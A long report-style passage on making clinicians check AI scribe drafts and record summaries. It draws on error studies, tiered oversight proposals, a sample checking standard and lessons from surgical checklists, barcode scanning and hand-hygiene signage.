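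Suppose an AI summary of that baby's stay said that the parents had been taught about temperature. That would be true, and the chart would support it. But a doctor who checked every word against the chart would still not learn that the parents were unconvinced, which the nurse knew and the next health visitor would need to know.

Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for when a person must verify an output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. A hospital can reduce the asymmetry by naming the people the reviewer must ask, such as the bedside nurse and the parents, and by letting the reviewer withhold a summary until they answer. The problem is not universal, since a hospital in one discussion had built senior review into its paediatric staffing, and Atiku and colleagues count this as oversight that worked.

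The doctor who reviews a scribe's note was at the visit and usually knows what the note should contain, but has to recall it. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested found more omissions when they looked for one listed fact at a time. A doctor can do something similar by recalling the reason for the visit, the main findings and any changes to treatment before opening the draft, and then looking for each of them. It is unknown whether this helps doctors, but it takes only a few seconds and prevents the draft from shaping what they remember.

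The software can't take over checking notes because it still misses most omissions. Its threshold for flagging a note also was not valid for notes from commercial scribes, so each hospital would have to set its own.

### Full reading or named fields

A standard can require doctors to read everything with equal care or to concentrate on the fields where errors are most common and most dangerous. Fox and colleagues recommend five places for close reading in a scribe's note:

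- Allergies and medicines. In one note, the paracetamol dose was half what the doctor had specified.
- Examination findings, especially after a telephone call.
- The patient's name and sex, unless they come from the record.
- The diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient. One product repeatedly left this out, once keeping the advice for gastroenteritis and dropping the word itself.
- Plans that the scribe records as done, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book.

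The corrections doctors make in practice suggest a similar list. Of the edits that Guo and colleagues classified, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. The five places don't include symptoms, which a practice should probably add.

Nawab's *VERIFY* (2026) proposes a fixed routine for signing: a six-item check with a mnemonic, four levels of risk, and questions to ask the supplier before buying. A mnemonic suits a task that doctors repeat twenty times a day. The proposal had not been peer reviewed when Nawab posted it in August 2026, and it relies on other people's evidence about how scribes fail rather than on a trial of the check itself.

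Selective checking may save less time than its supporters hope, because conscientious doctors read everything anyway. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three physicians 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses were following their treatment. The researchers had designed the software for quick checking, with each section of text beside a chart of the data behind it. The physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no safety-critical problems. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no better than writing the report by hand. Zhang and colleagues use the term "accountability paradox" for this pattern, in which physicians verify everything, however good the draft, because they can't delegate responsibility.

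The evidence for the paradox is thin. Three physicians gave their impressions of how much time they had saved. The researchers had chosen the cases mostly for their high risk, and the physicians knew their reviews were being studied. In Biro's simulation with portal messages, other doctors were equally accountable but less thorough.

A selective standard would save a thorough doctor little time unless the employer accepted responsibility for what the doctor had not checked, but it would at least give a hurried doctor a minimum to meet. The most workable compromise is for the doctor to read the whole draft once for sense and compare only the fields the standard names with a source. Reading the whole draft gives the doctor a chance to notice an odd sentence anywhere, and the comparisons, which take longest, are limited to the fields where an error would do the most harm.

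### One standard or several tiers

The same check can't suit both a scheduling reminder and a suggested diagnosis, even though a single standard is easy to remember. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose four tiers. Tier 0, the strictest, covers final diagnoses and chemotherapy doses. Here AI may only offer information, and the physician makes and explicitly confirms the decision. Tier 1 covers drafting and summarising, where the clinician checks for accuracy and omissions. Tier 2 includes lists of possible diagnoses and drug warnings. The clinician must reason independently and then accept, change or reject the suggestion. Tier 3 lets software carry out routine steps, such as scheduling follow-up, within fixed rules and with later monitoring.

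The hospital places each task in a tier, then looks for reasons to check the output more closely. Pan and colleagues list four: how much harm an error would do, how urgent or irreversible the next step is, how uncertain the output is or how much it conflicts with the clinician's view, and whether bias in the software could disadvantage some patients. One doctor can hardly detect bias case by case, so the hospital should use its own data to identify in advance the situations where bias could do this.

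The framework from Pan and colleagues is a reasoned proposal that has not been tested in a trial, and it is too lenient on notes. It places them in tier 1, which it describes as low-risk and readily verifiable tasks. At UC Davis, about one draft in 19 contained a serious error, and the doctor's memory may be the only record of the conversation that could reveal it. The tiers would be more useful if hospitals applied them to the contents of a note as well as to the type of document. A note that records a cold can stay in tier 1, but a change to a blood thinner should get a tier 2 check, even though the same scribe wrote both.

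Notes from some consultations also need closer reading. In the British survey, 38% of scribe users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex history.

Sorin and Klang (2026) also point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that other clinicians and programs may copy a signed note into later notes, referrals and AI summaries. A wrong dose can therefore reach people who never saw the original note, so a practice should consider those later readers when it rates the harm of an error.

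### Missed errors and review time

A rough calculation shows what a standard might achieve. It assumes that a doctor signs 20 notes a day, 5.3% of the drafts contain a significant error, the doctor reads 70% of the drafts, and the doctor notices the error in 80% of the faulty drafts they read. The error rate comes from UC Davis, and the other figures are illustrative.

Faulty drafts per day = 20 × 0.053 = 1.06

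Faulty notes reaching the record = 1.06 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.47

The doctor starts with about one faulty draft a day and signs about 0.47 a day, or roughly one every two working days. Of the 0.47, about 0.32 come from notes the doctor never read and 0.15 from notes the doctor read without spotting the error. Reading every note would cut the total to 0.21. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90%, while still skipping 30% of the notes, would cut it only to 0.39. On these assumptions, a practice gains more from getting every note read than from improving how well doctors spot errors.

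The 80% is a guess and may be too high. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors, notes that the published evidence does not measure whether physicians catch the errors in AI notes. If they caught only a third, as doctors did with the portal messages, about 0.71 faulty notes a day would reach the record even if they read every note. The 5.3% may be too low, since it includes only the errors that physicians noticed.

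Checking all 20 notes at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which is more than scribes save in most large studies. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. Scribe users' time fell by 0.2 minutes more per note, or four minutes over 20 notes.

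Smaller studies are more encouraging. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 11.2% of simulated consultations with a scribe and 36.3% without one. But the consultations, including review, were not significantly shorter with a scribe.

The measured savings of 16 minutes a day already account for whatever checking the clinicians did, so only the checking that the new standard adds should be subtracted from them, not the full 40 minutes. With 20 notes a day, an extra 48 seconds a note would use up the whole 16 minutes. Researchers have seldom measured time and accuracy together. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, balanced its groups on time spent in notes, but according to Fox and colleagues it collected reports of errors by survey and did not audit the notes.

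The same arithmetic helps a practice choose between full reading and a check of named fields. If the check takes one minute and doctors do it for every note, it takes 20 minutes a day, compared with 28 for a full reading of 70% of the notes. If doctors detect errors equally well either way, the shorter check catches more significant errors as long as the named fields contain over 70% of them. Fox and colleagues sorted most of their findings into 17 groups. Their models rated 295 of the findings in those groups as highly important, and 239 of these (81%) were in the five places the researchers recommend checking. Their method counts some errors twice and probably undercounts omissions, so a practice should calculate the share from its own pilot before relying on it.

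### A specimen standard

This sample is for a general practice whose doctors review notes of their own consultations. The practice should adjust the fields and the time to fit its pilot.

1. Check each draft before the next patient if you can, and always before the end of the session.
2. Before you open the draft, recall why the patient came, what you found, what you changed and what should happen next. Look for each of these in the draft.
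3. Read the whole draft once, then make these comparisons:

| Field | Compare with |
|---|---|
| Name, age and sex | The patient's record |
| Allergies and current medicines | The record and what the patient told you; if they conflict, ask the patient |
| Any drug you started, stopped or changed | The new prescription, including dose and frequency |
| Examination findings | What you remember examining; delete anything you did not do |
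| Diagnosis | What you told the patient, including how sure you were |
| Symptoms, including those the patient denied | Your memory, and the transcript if in doubt |
| Tests, referrals and follow-up | The orders you placed; keep "planned" separate from "done" |

4. Allow two minutes for a routine note. Take longer, with the transcript open, if you changed a high-risk medicine, several people spoke or the history was complex.
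5. If you can't confirm a statement that matters, ask the patient. Otherwise delete it or mark it as unconfirmed.
6. Don't sign a draft you haven't read. Until you sign, nobody may act on it or send it out.
7. Before you open a drafted reply to a patient, read the patient's message and decide on your answer. Before you look at a suggested diagnosis, write down your own.
8. Before you act on a fact in a record summary, open the note it came from. For a hospital stay, also ask a person who cared for the patient what is missing.
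9. The practice sets aside 40 minutes for every 20 notes. It repeats the pilot, and revises this page, whenever the supplier makes a major change to the scribe.

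## Introducing the requirement into daily work

A hospital or practice that has written a checking standard still has to fit it into its clinicians' working day. Few researchers have studied how best to introduce a check on AI output. But researchers have documented in detail how hospital staff responded to two earlier compulsory safety checks, the surgical checklist and the barcode scan for medicines.

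### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items that the surgical team confirms together, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In a study published in 2009, the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Many health services adopted it quickly. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

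Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, so the checklist may have helped, but they rule out anything close to the near-halving reported in 2009.

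Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. That figure is open to doubt, as the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) suggests. According to PSNet's *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance*, Singer and colleagues found in 2016 that surgical teams carried out checklists as intended in only 3% of cases. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for 39% of operations after it became compulsory.

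Conley, Singer and colleagues (2011, *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation*) interviewed surgeons and implementation leaders at five Washington State hospitals in late 2009 about how their hospitals introduced the surgical safety checklist. Staff supported the checklist and used it thoroughly when leaders explained why the hospital was adopting it and taught them in detail how to use it. When leaders did neither, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually stopped using it, even though it was still required throughout the hospital.

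In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist, so it isn't clear that they failed to explain it. The quality of these programmes may have varied a great deal, though, because the province didn't require formal team training. Conley and colleagues learned from interviews whether staff accepted and used the checklist, but did not measure patient outcomes. Urbach and colleagues did measure them, but relied on the hospitals' own reports of what happened in the operating room. The Washington study offers managers a plausible way to win staff over, and the Ontario study suggests that hospitals may report near-perfect compliance and still see little or no benefit.

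### The barcode scan

Before giving a medicine, a nurse in a hospital with barcode checks scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's label. The software compares both with the prescription and warns of a mismatch. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of these checks at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the software's logs.

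Researchers found 15 kinds of workaround to barcode scanning. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their own belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. When a dose needed several packets, some nurses scanned one packet several times, so they would miss a packet of the wrong strength. Hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and the second nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking.

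In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses bypassed the scan or overrode its warning for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patient checks. The reasons they entered mostly concerned equipment. They attributed 24,620 of 31,772 medicine overrides (77%) to scanning failures, without further explanation, and 5,062 (16%) to a missing or unreadable barcode. They attributed 3,631 of 6,035 patient overrides (60%) to a missing or unreadable wristband, and 1,334 (22%) to a dead battery or other broken equipment. Some of these reasons may have been excuses, but the researchers saw many of the same faults. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

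One health system replaced all the batteries, a problem that a lecture on patient safety would not have fixed. However, Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reports that a recent observational study by Mulac and colleagues found such problems were still rampant.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A clinician can tick "reviewed" on an AI draft without checking it, just as a surgical team can tick off a checklist without doing the checks. A hospital that measures verification by counting ticks could therefore repeat Ontario's experience. The barcode findings also apply, because doctors will check drafts from memory if the transcript takes six clicks to open.

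The differences mostly make AI output harder to check. A surgical team goes through its checklist together, so colleagues notice when someone skips an item, whereas a doctor reads a draft alone. A barcode scan compares two codes and gives a definite answer, and the system logs each override. A doctor reading an AI scribe's note has to judge whether it is right, and the record may not show how carefully the doctor read it.

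Clinicians who use AI scribes have a stronger motive to resist checking than surgical teams had to resist the surgical checklist, and they can avoid it more easily. Organisations often buy scribes to save time, and every minute of checking reduces that saving, whereas hospitals did not adopt the checklist to save time. A doctor can also avoid the check by writing the note unaided, while a surgical team has to operate with or without the checklist.

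### The workload objection

Clinicians object that checking uses up the time the tool was meant to save. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, tried to explain why tools that do well in pilots lose support later. They searched seven health-professional forums on Reddit for posts from 2024 and 2025 about AI documentation tools in routine use. They kept 39 of 2,645 pieces of text, all from five discussion threads. The nursing forum supplied 39% of the texts they kept, and the forum for doctors in training supplied 25%.

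Clinicians may have a "verification budget", a limit on the mental effort they will spend checking an AI tool's output. Each draft uses up some of it, and drafts from an unreliable tool use up more because they need closer reading. Once the work exceeds the limit, clinicians tend to reject the tool altogether. One poster called the output "untrustworthy garbage" and could never tell whether its statements were real.

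Managers can fill the time that AI tools save with extra appointments, which leaves less time for verification. One clinician described a job offer that paired AI tools with a demand to "eventually see at least 21 patients a day". Another advised colleagues to limit such expectations at the start, because they are much harder to reduce later. When the support team leaves after the launch, templates break and clinicians have to copy sections of the note into the record by hand.

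The budget is best treated as a hypothesis. Atiku and Olakotan interviewed nobody and could not confirm that the posters were clinicians. People are more likely to post about a tool that annoys them, and 39 extracts are not enough to estimate how common the problem is. Some of the quotations are about medical AI in general, including one about health insurers' attempts to replace doctors with it in the 1990s. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish a point at which checking stops working, or whether tired clinicians file unsafe notes.

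The hypothesis predicts trouble with tools that err often, whereas automation complacency is a problem with tools that rarely do. Both could be true, so a hospital that replaced an inaccurate AI scribe with an accurate one might solve the first problem but face the second.

Other evidence somewhat supports the workload objection. In the newborn-discharge research by Atiku and colleagues, a rehabilitation clinician described an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's medicines without explaining why the hospital had chosen them, so someone had to find the reasons in the original records. That research also drew on Reddit and shares two researchers with the budget study, so it is hardly independent. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a commercial polling firm. In it,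 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output, and 63% said AI had added tasks without removing old ones. The survey covered risk alerts and staffing software as well as scribes. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of the wider research, it is unclear whether these tools reduce mental effort overall or move it from writing to checking.

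### What nurses and their unions object to

Nurses often have to act on AI output they did not ask for. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report from the AI Now Institute, begins with a fictional nurse based on the combined experiences of real nurses. She spends part of a night shift checking AI summaries and orders for errors, although she never wanted an office job.

National Nurses United, an American union, is one of the labour movement's most forceful critics of AI. According to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the union argues that AI systems raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and give worse results for patients from underserved communities. When it surveyed its members, significant numbers disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and shift handover notes. The union does not rule out that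 AI could help nurses. Many other unions are less hostile and mainly ask for a say in how employers introduce AI.

These objections support checking more than they oppose it, because a nurse who disagrees with a handover note needs the authority to correct it. Only 38% of the nurses in the Black Book survey felt safe overriding AI. Nurses will make few corrections if their hospital requires them to check output but makes them defend every correction to a manager.

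Some staff also fear for their jobs. In July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 nurses who reviewed patients' records for insurers. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* reports their union's claim that software from Datavant had replaced them, in breach of a contract won after a 41-day strike. The hospital called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), the nurses had used the software for a few months and at first thought it was meant to clear the backlog from the strike. Although the dispute was not about checking AI notes, it helps explain why nurses who are asked to correct a tool's mistakes might suspect that they are training their replacement. If a hospital has no plan to replace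 them, it should say so in writing.

Unions can also put the terms into a contract. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their new contract. Such a contract could include time for checking, which a new manager could not easily remove.

### Four forms of resistance

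| Form | What a clinician might do | Where it shows | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Tells the manager that they won't check drafts under the present terms | Meetings, letters, contract negotiations | The reason they give, such as time, liability or jobs |
| Workaround | Checks a changed dose against a copied medication list because the prescription screen is slow | Watching people work; sometimes software logs | The step they are avoiding |
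| Nominal compliance | Approves ten drafts in a row without reading them | Hardly at all in routine figures | Whether they had time to read, and whether they still expect to find errors |
| Abandoning the tool | Goes back to typing notes, or uses an app the hospital has not approved | A falling share of notes drafted by the approved scribe | Whether checking takes longer than writing |

A manager who relies on compliance figures will worry about doctors who openly refuse the requirement, even though these doctors give a reason the manager can act on. The manager will overlook doctors who approve everything unread, because their records are perfect and only an audit can show that they aren't checking.

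Workarounds and nominal compliance overlap, but they need different remedies. A nurse who scans a barcode on a doorjamb is usually trying to get the right medicine to the right patient despite an obstacle, so removing the obstacle may be enough. A second nurse who confirms a drug without looking has stopped doing the check, which a better scanner won't fix.

Closer monitoring may only change how clinicians resist the requirement. In the Black Book survey, 65% of nurses felt watched by at least one AI system, and 52% had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. If a hospital announces that it will time how long doctors keep a draft open, some will leave it open without reading it.

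Abandoning the tool can be reasonable. A doctor who types quickly and sees complicated patients may write a better note unaided, with no scribe errors to catch. The hospital loses money on the licence, but the patient may be no worse off. Replacing the approved scribe with one the doctor chooses is more dangerous. Preston and colleagues cite research suggesting that some clinicians already adopt these tools without oversight from their organisation.

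### A voluntary start or a rule from day one

Starting with volunteers lets a hospital find faults in the check before requiring it of everyone. If a hospital imposes a check before it works smoothly, staff will learn workarounds, which they may keep using after the faults are fixed. Volunteers can also vouch for the check to doubtful colleagues. Urbach and colleagues note that people may carry out a check less well when they have no choice. In ACS Clinical Congress News' *Surgical Safety Checklist still faces implementation challenges 10 years later*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, who promoted the checklist, says that health care first teaches people the right thing and then, in frustration, mandates it. He thinks this produces "stacks of guidelines" without much change.

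One argument for requiring verification from the first day is that a wrong dose is just as dangerous to patients whose doctors did not volunteer. Early habits also tend to last, and a doctor who spends three months signing drafts unread will find it hard to start reading them. Volunteers are unusually keen, so their experience may mislead people planning for other doctors. Enthusiasm may also matter less than those who favor starting with volunteers think. In Ontario, hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late. But adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month, shortly before public reporting began.

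The choice is easier if the organisation separates using the tool from checking its output. Clinicians can volunteer to use the scribe, and they can help decide which fields to compare and when. But anyone who uses it with a real patient should have to check its drafts from the first note onward. NHS England already expects this, even during pilots.

### The order of work

The organisation should first consult the clinicians who will do the checking, while it can still change the plan. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at the American health systems Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic now help shape AI investments and tool design. A practice can do this on a small scale by giving each doctor the proposed standard and five sample drafts to check, and timing the checks. It should also consult receptionists and others who act on the notes, since they will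 find some errors that doctors miss. It should answer each objection in writing, even when the answer is no.

The next step is a pilot in one unit. It can start with volunteers, as the UC Davis pilot did. After the volunteers have found the worst faults, the pilot should expand to include every clinician in the unit who will use the scribe, including the sceptics. Pilots usually get extra technical support, so the last few weeks should run without it to test whether the check still works.

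The organisation should then fix the interface before asking more people to use it. Preston and colleagues argue that the organisation must decide what information reviewers can use and how they should resolve conflicts between the note, the orders and the rest of the record. In the case of the dizzy patient, the screen could show the draft's "ramipril 5 mg" beside the new prescription for 2.5 mg, so the doctor would see the conflict without searching for it. The transcript should open at the relevant passage, and correcting a sentence should take no more effort than approving it.

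Clinicians need protected time during the pilot, or it will test the check under conditions they can't meet. A practice that allows 40 minutes for 20 notes could book two 20-minute blocks, one at the end of each session, and mark them as unavailable to patients. These blocks replace some of the time doctors used to spend writing notes. Atiku points out that clinicians also have to explain the scribe to patients, deal with refusals and speak in ways that the software can capture, and the blocks don't cover that work.

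Atiku and Olakotan recommend that contracts reserve the time saved for recovery or better care. At a minimum, managers should promise not to increase the number of appointments before the first formal review. A finance director may object that the scribe can't pay for itself on those terms. If the purchase makes sense only when doctors don't check the notes, the organisation should know that before signing.

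Once clinicians in the pilot unit can finish their checks in the time allowed, the organisation can extend the requirement one unit at a time. In each new unit, a colleague from an earlier one should explain why the check exists and demonstrate it on a real draft, as the more successful hospitals in Washington did with the surgical checklist. Scott & White Memorial Hospital in Texas introduced its checklist in a similar order in 2010. Three surgeons ran a small trial, and the design team adjusted the checklist. The hospital then ran an education campaign, with a compulsory online course, a test and a video of the process, before a fixed start date of 1 September. Its staff surveys, a month before the introduction and a year after it, measured only acceptance.

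Before it extends the requirement, the organisation should schedule the first review, perhaps for three months after the last unit starts. By then the novelty will have worn off and managers may be tempted to add appointments. Atiku and Olakotan propose that one group judge the savings and a separate group judge whether clinicians can still check properly. The tool could not be renewed or expanded while a safety objection was unresolved, however much money it saved. They have not tested this arrangement. A small practice can't staff two committees, but it can have someone other than the partner who negotiated the scribe's contract decide whether doctors have enough time to check its notes.

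## Wording and presenting the requirement

Once a practice has decided what doctors must check and when, it has to tell them, perhaps in an email from a senior partner, at a training session, or in a sentence on the screen where doctors sign their notes. Research on hand hygiene in hospitals suggests that the right words can help for a couple of weeks but may make little difference over several months. Managers may still be tempted to expect a lot from a well-written notice, because they can change the wording in minutes, whereas protected time and a better screen cost money.

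### What can change while the rule stays the same

Framing is how an organisation presents a requirement, including the purpose it gives, who announces it and how much choice it leaves clinicians. For example, a practice might require doctors to compare every changed dose in an AI draft with the new prescription. It could justify this rule in four ways, all of which can be true at once. It could say the check protects patients, such as the dizzy man whose draft had the wrong ramipril dose. It could stress legal protection for doctors, who are responsible for whatever they sign. It could present the check as a way for managers to monitor staff. Or it could appeal to professional skill, because only the doctor who was in the room can judge whether the note is right.

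A manager, a regulator or a colleague who has used the scribe for months might present the requirement. The practice can't let doctors choose whether to check, but it can let them choose whether to use the scribe, when in the session to check, and in what order. In Stanford's emergency department, for example, physicians decided patient by patient whether to use the scribe, and a section of the note template documented that the clinician had reviewed the draft, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*.

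Managers worry about choice mainly because of reactance, which is people's resistance when they feel their freedom to decide is being taken away. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, describe it as anger that motivates people to regain that freedom. They measure it by asking how frustrated, annoyed and disturbed people feel about a policy, and how much they think it restricts them. A doctor who feels this way can quietly regain some freedom by signing drafts without reading them.

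### One word on a hand-hygiene sign

Like hand cleaning, checking an AI draft is a small, repetitive task that mainly protects someone else, and skipping it seldom has a visible consequence.

Grant and Hofmann tested whether hospital staff would clean their hands more often if a sign mentioned patients instead of the staff themselves (*It's Not All About Me*, 2011). They expected health workers to underestimate their own risk, partly because most could remember skipping hand hygiene without falling ill. Similarly, a doctor who has signed hundreds of drafts without trouble may dismiss a warning about complaints or liability.

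In the first experiment, Grant and Hofmann randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and another replaced "you" with "patients". The third carried the hospital managers' slogan, "Gel in, wash out". A team that didn't know the hypothesis weighed the dispensers' contents to measure how much staff used in the two weeks before and two weeks after the signs went up.

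Nine months later, the researchers repeated the comparison in eight other units of the same hospital, without the managers' slogan. They paired units with similar patients and put the "you" sign in one unit of each pair and the "patients" sign in the other. Covert observers with nursing training recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient.

| Sign | Share of soap and gel used, before and after | Share of occasions when staff cleaned their hands, before and after |
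|---|---|---|
| "you" | 35.5%, 34.0% | 80.0%, 79.7% |
| "patients" | 37.3%, 54.2% | 80.7%, 89.2% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2%, 40.1% | Not tested |

The first experiment provides the stronger evidence because Grant and Hofmann directly tested whether the three signs produced different changes, and found that they did (p = 0.04). However, staff could read the sign at one dispenser and use another.

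The second experiment found a significant rise in adherence with the "patients" sign and none with the "you" sign, but this doesn't prove that the signs had different effects. The published counts imply that adherence rose by 8.8 percentage points more with the "patients" sign. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, however, runs from about −5 to 23 points, even if every observation was independent. Physicians' adherence rose with both signs, from 72.4% to 92.9% with "patients" and from 72.7% to 87.5% with "you", though each of these figures comes from fewer than 30 observations. Technicians, pharmacists and other support staff didn't improve with either sign.

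Both experiments took place in one hospital and measured behaviour for only two weeks with the signs in place. Hofmann was also cautious about the results in *A sign of change for hand hygiene*, where he presents patient-focused signs as one of several ways to improve hand hygiene and doesn't expect them to solve the problem.

### The same idea in nine hospitals

Other researchers then designed signs on similar principles, including Reisinger, Perencevich and colleagues (2014) in *Improving Hand Hygiene Compliance with Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*. Some of the same team later ran a much larger trial, reported in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* (Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues, 2019), with signs in 58 units of nine hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The paper cites Reisinger's study and Grant and Hofmann's among the evidence that messages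 work better when they stress benefits, particularly to patients. All the signs in the trial therefore stressed benefits to patients.

To test whether changing the signs would stop staff from getting used to them, Vander Weg and colleagues randomly assigned units to keep the same sign or change it monthly or weekly. Observers with a cover story stood in the hallways and recorded more than 32,000 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. Before the trial, staff did so on 48.9% of entries to patients' rooms and 63.8% of exits. In the six months or so after the new signs went up, the figures were 50.1% and 65.2%, and neither increase was significant. In the units that changed signs weekly, adherence declined by 1.9% a week at room entry and 0.8% at exit, which the researchers say could be due to chance.

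This trial doesn't refute Grant and Hofmann, because it compared patient-focused signs with whatever had hung on the walls before, and no unit received a "you" sign. The signs were also small and hung at the door rather than near the bed, and the researchers collected fewer observations than they planned. But the trial covered more hospitals and lasted far longer, so it is a better guide to what a patient-focused notice will achieve after its first few weeks. Reminding people that they are being watched may work no better. Healio's *Placards do not improve hand hygiene adherence* (2019) reports that placards in a Denver hospital, one of which showed eyes looking at the reader, produced no measurable improvement.

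A sentence above the "sign" button would probably lose its effect in the same way, since a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see it 20 times. Replacing the sentence every week is unlikely to help. The practice should explain the rule's purpose when announcing it and use the screen space to show something that changes with each patient, such as the dose in the draft next to the dose in the prescription.

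### Support, enforcement and who is asking

McDermott, Yardley and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a computer delivered, theory based intervention for guideline implementation*, interviewed 33 general practitioners in the south of England about on-screen prompts. The prompts would appear during consultations and encourage doctors to follow guidelines on antibiotics for respiratory infections and on preventing a second stroke. The first 22 doctors discussed paper versions, and the other 11 tried a computer prototype while thinking aloud.

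The doctors rejected anything they saw as enforcement but welcomed the same kind of information as support for their own decisions. One said, "I've not come into the room to be shouted at." In response, the researchers added a cancel option to every page and a menu that let doctors choose what to read. They also removed recommendations from the pages of extra information. Doctors in the later interviews mostly liked the prompts.

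Doctors were free to ignore the prompts, but a check that they can dismiss is not a requirement, so a hospital can copy the menu but would have to leave out the cancel button. The interviews also recorded only what doctors expected to do, and a general practitioner who praises a polite prompt may still close it unread when busy.

Weiss, Kramer and colleagues (2016) studied something closer to a compulsory check in *Attitudes of pediatric intensive care unit physicians*. They interviewed 14 physicians across Canada about cognitive aids: checklists, algorithm cards and similar tools that reduce the burden on memory. The physicians were generally less receptive to aids that a hospital or regulator imposed. Three feared for their autonomy, and three objected that administrators might introduce an aid without consulting them. One physician at a highly specialised hospital complained that imposed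 tools suit the average patient: "I don't want to be forced to practice in the median."

Yet eight of the 14 physicians Weiss interviewed accepted that administrators and regulators should be able to impose an aid when compelling evidence shows that it improves care. Two pointed out that few other ways exist to make physicians comply. Weiss recruited the physicians through his own professional network, so the proportion is weak evidence about doctors in general, but the interviews show that physicians can dislike having an aid imposed and still accept a justified rule.

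A hospital that wants to meet this condition can use its own pilot to show doctors how often drafts contain serious errors, as UC Davis did, but it is much harder to show that doctors who follow the new standard will catch those errors. An honest announcement would present the error rate as established and say that the hospital intends to measure whether the standard helps doctors catch the errors.

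Six of the physicians thought an aid was more likely to succeed if a member of their own group had developed it and the unit had made it part of its culture. Four described local "champions" who encouraged colleagues to use aids. McDermott and colleagues found that doctors cared whether a guideline came from a credible source, so outside authority can also help. A notice could name a colleague who took part in the pilot and cite the regulator's rule. None of these studies compared messengers in an experiment, so this advice depends on what doctors say about themselves.

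Senior doctors should also follow the rule themselves. One experienced physician told Weiss that they seldom used such aids but expected junior colleagues to, and found this "kind of entertaining" when they said it aloud. Trainees will notice if a partner announces a checking rule and then signs drafts without reading them.

### Does compulsion backfire?

Two sets of experiments on vaccination reached opposite conclusions about whether mandates provoke harmful reactance. In June 2020, Sprengholz and colleagues asked 993 people in Germany to imagine that vaccination against COVID-19 was either compulsory or voluntary. On a scale from 1 to 7, reactance averaged 3.44 in the compulsory group and 2.54 in the voluntary group. Participants with higher reactance had weaker intentions to get a flu vaccination, which remained voluntary.

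Some participants also read why high vaccination rates matter, either for public health or for the economy. Both explanations reduced the reactance that compulsion provoked, with no clear difference between them. But the effect was modest among people who already disliked mandates. Compulsion raised their reactance by an estimated 4.3 points without an explanation and 3.5 points with one. People who favoured a mandate were more annoyed by the voluntary policy, which suggests that careful doctors might resent a practice that lets their colleagues skip the check.

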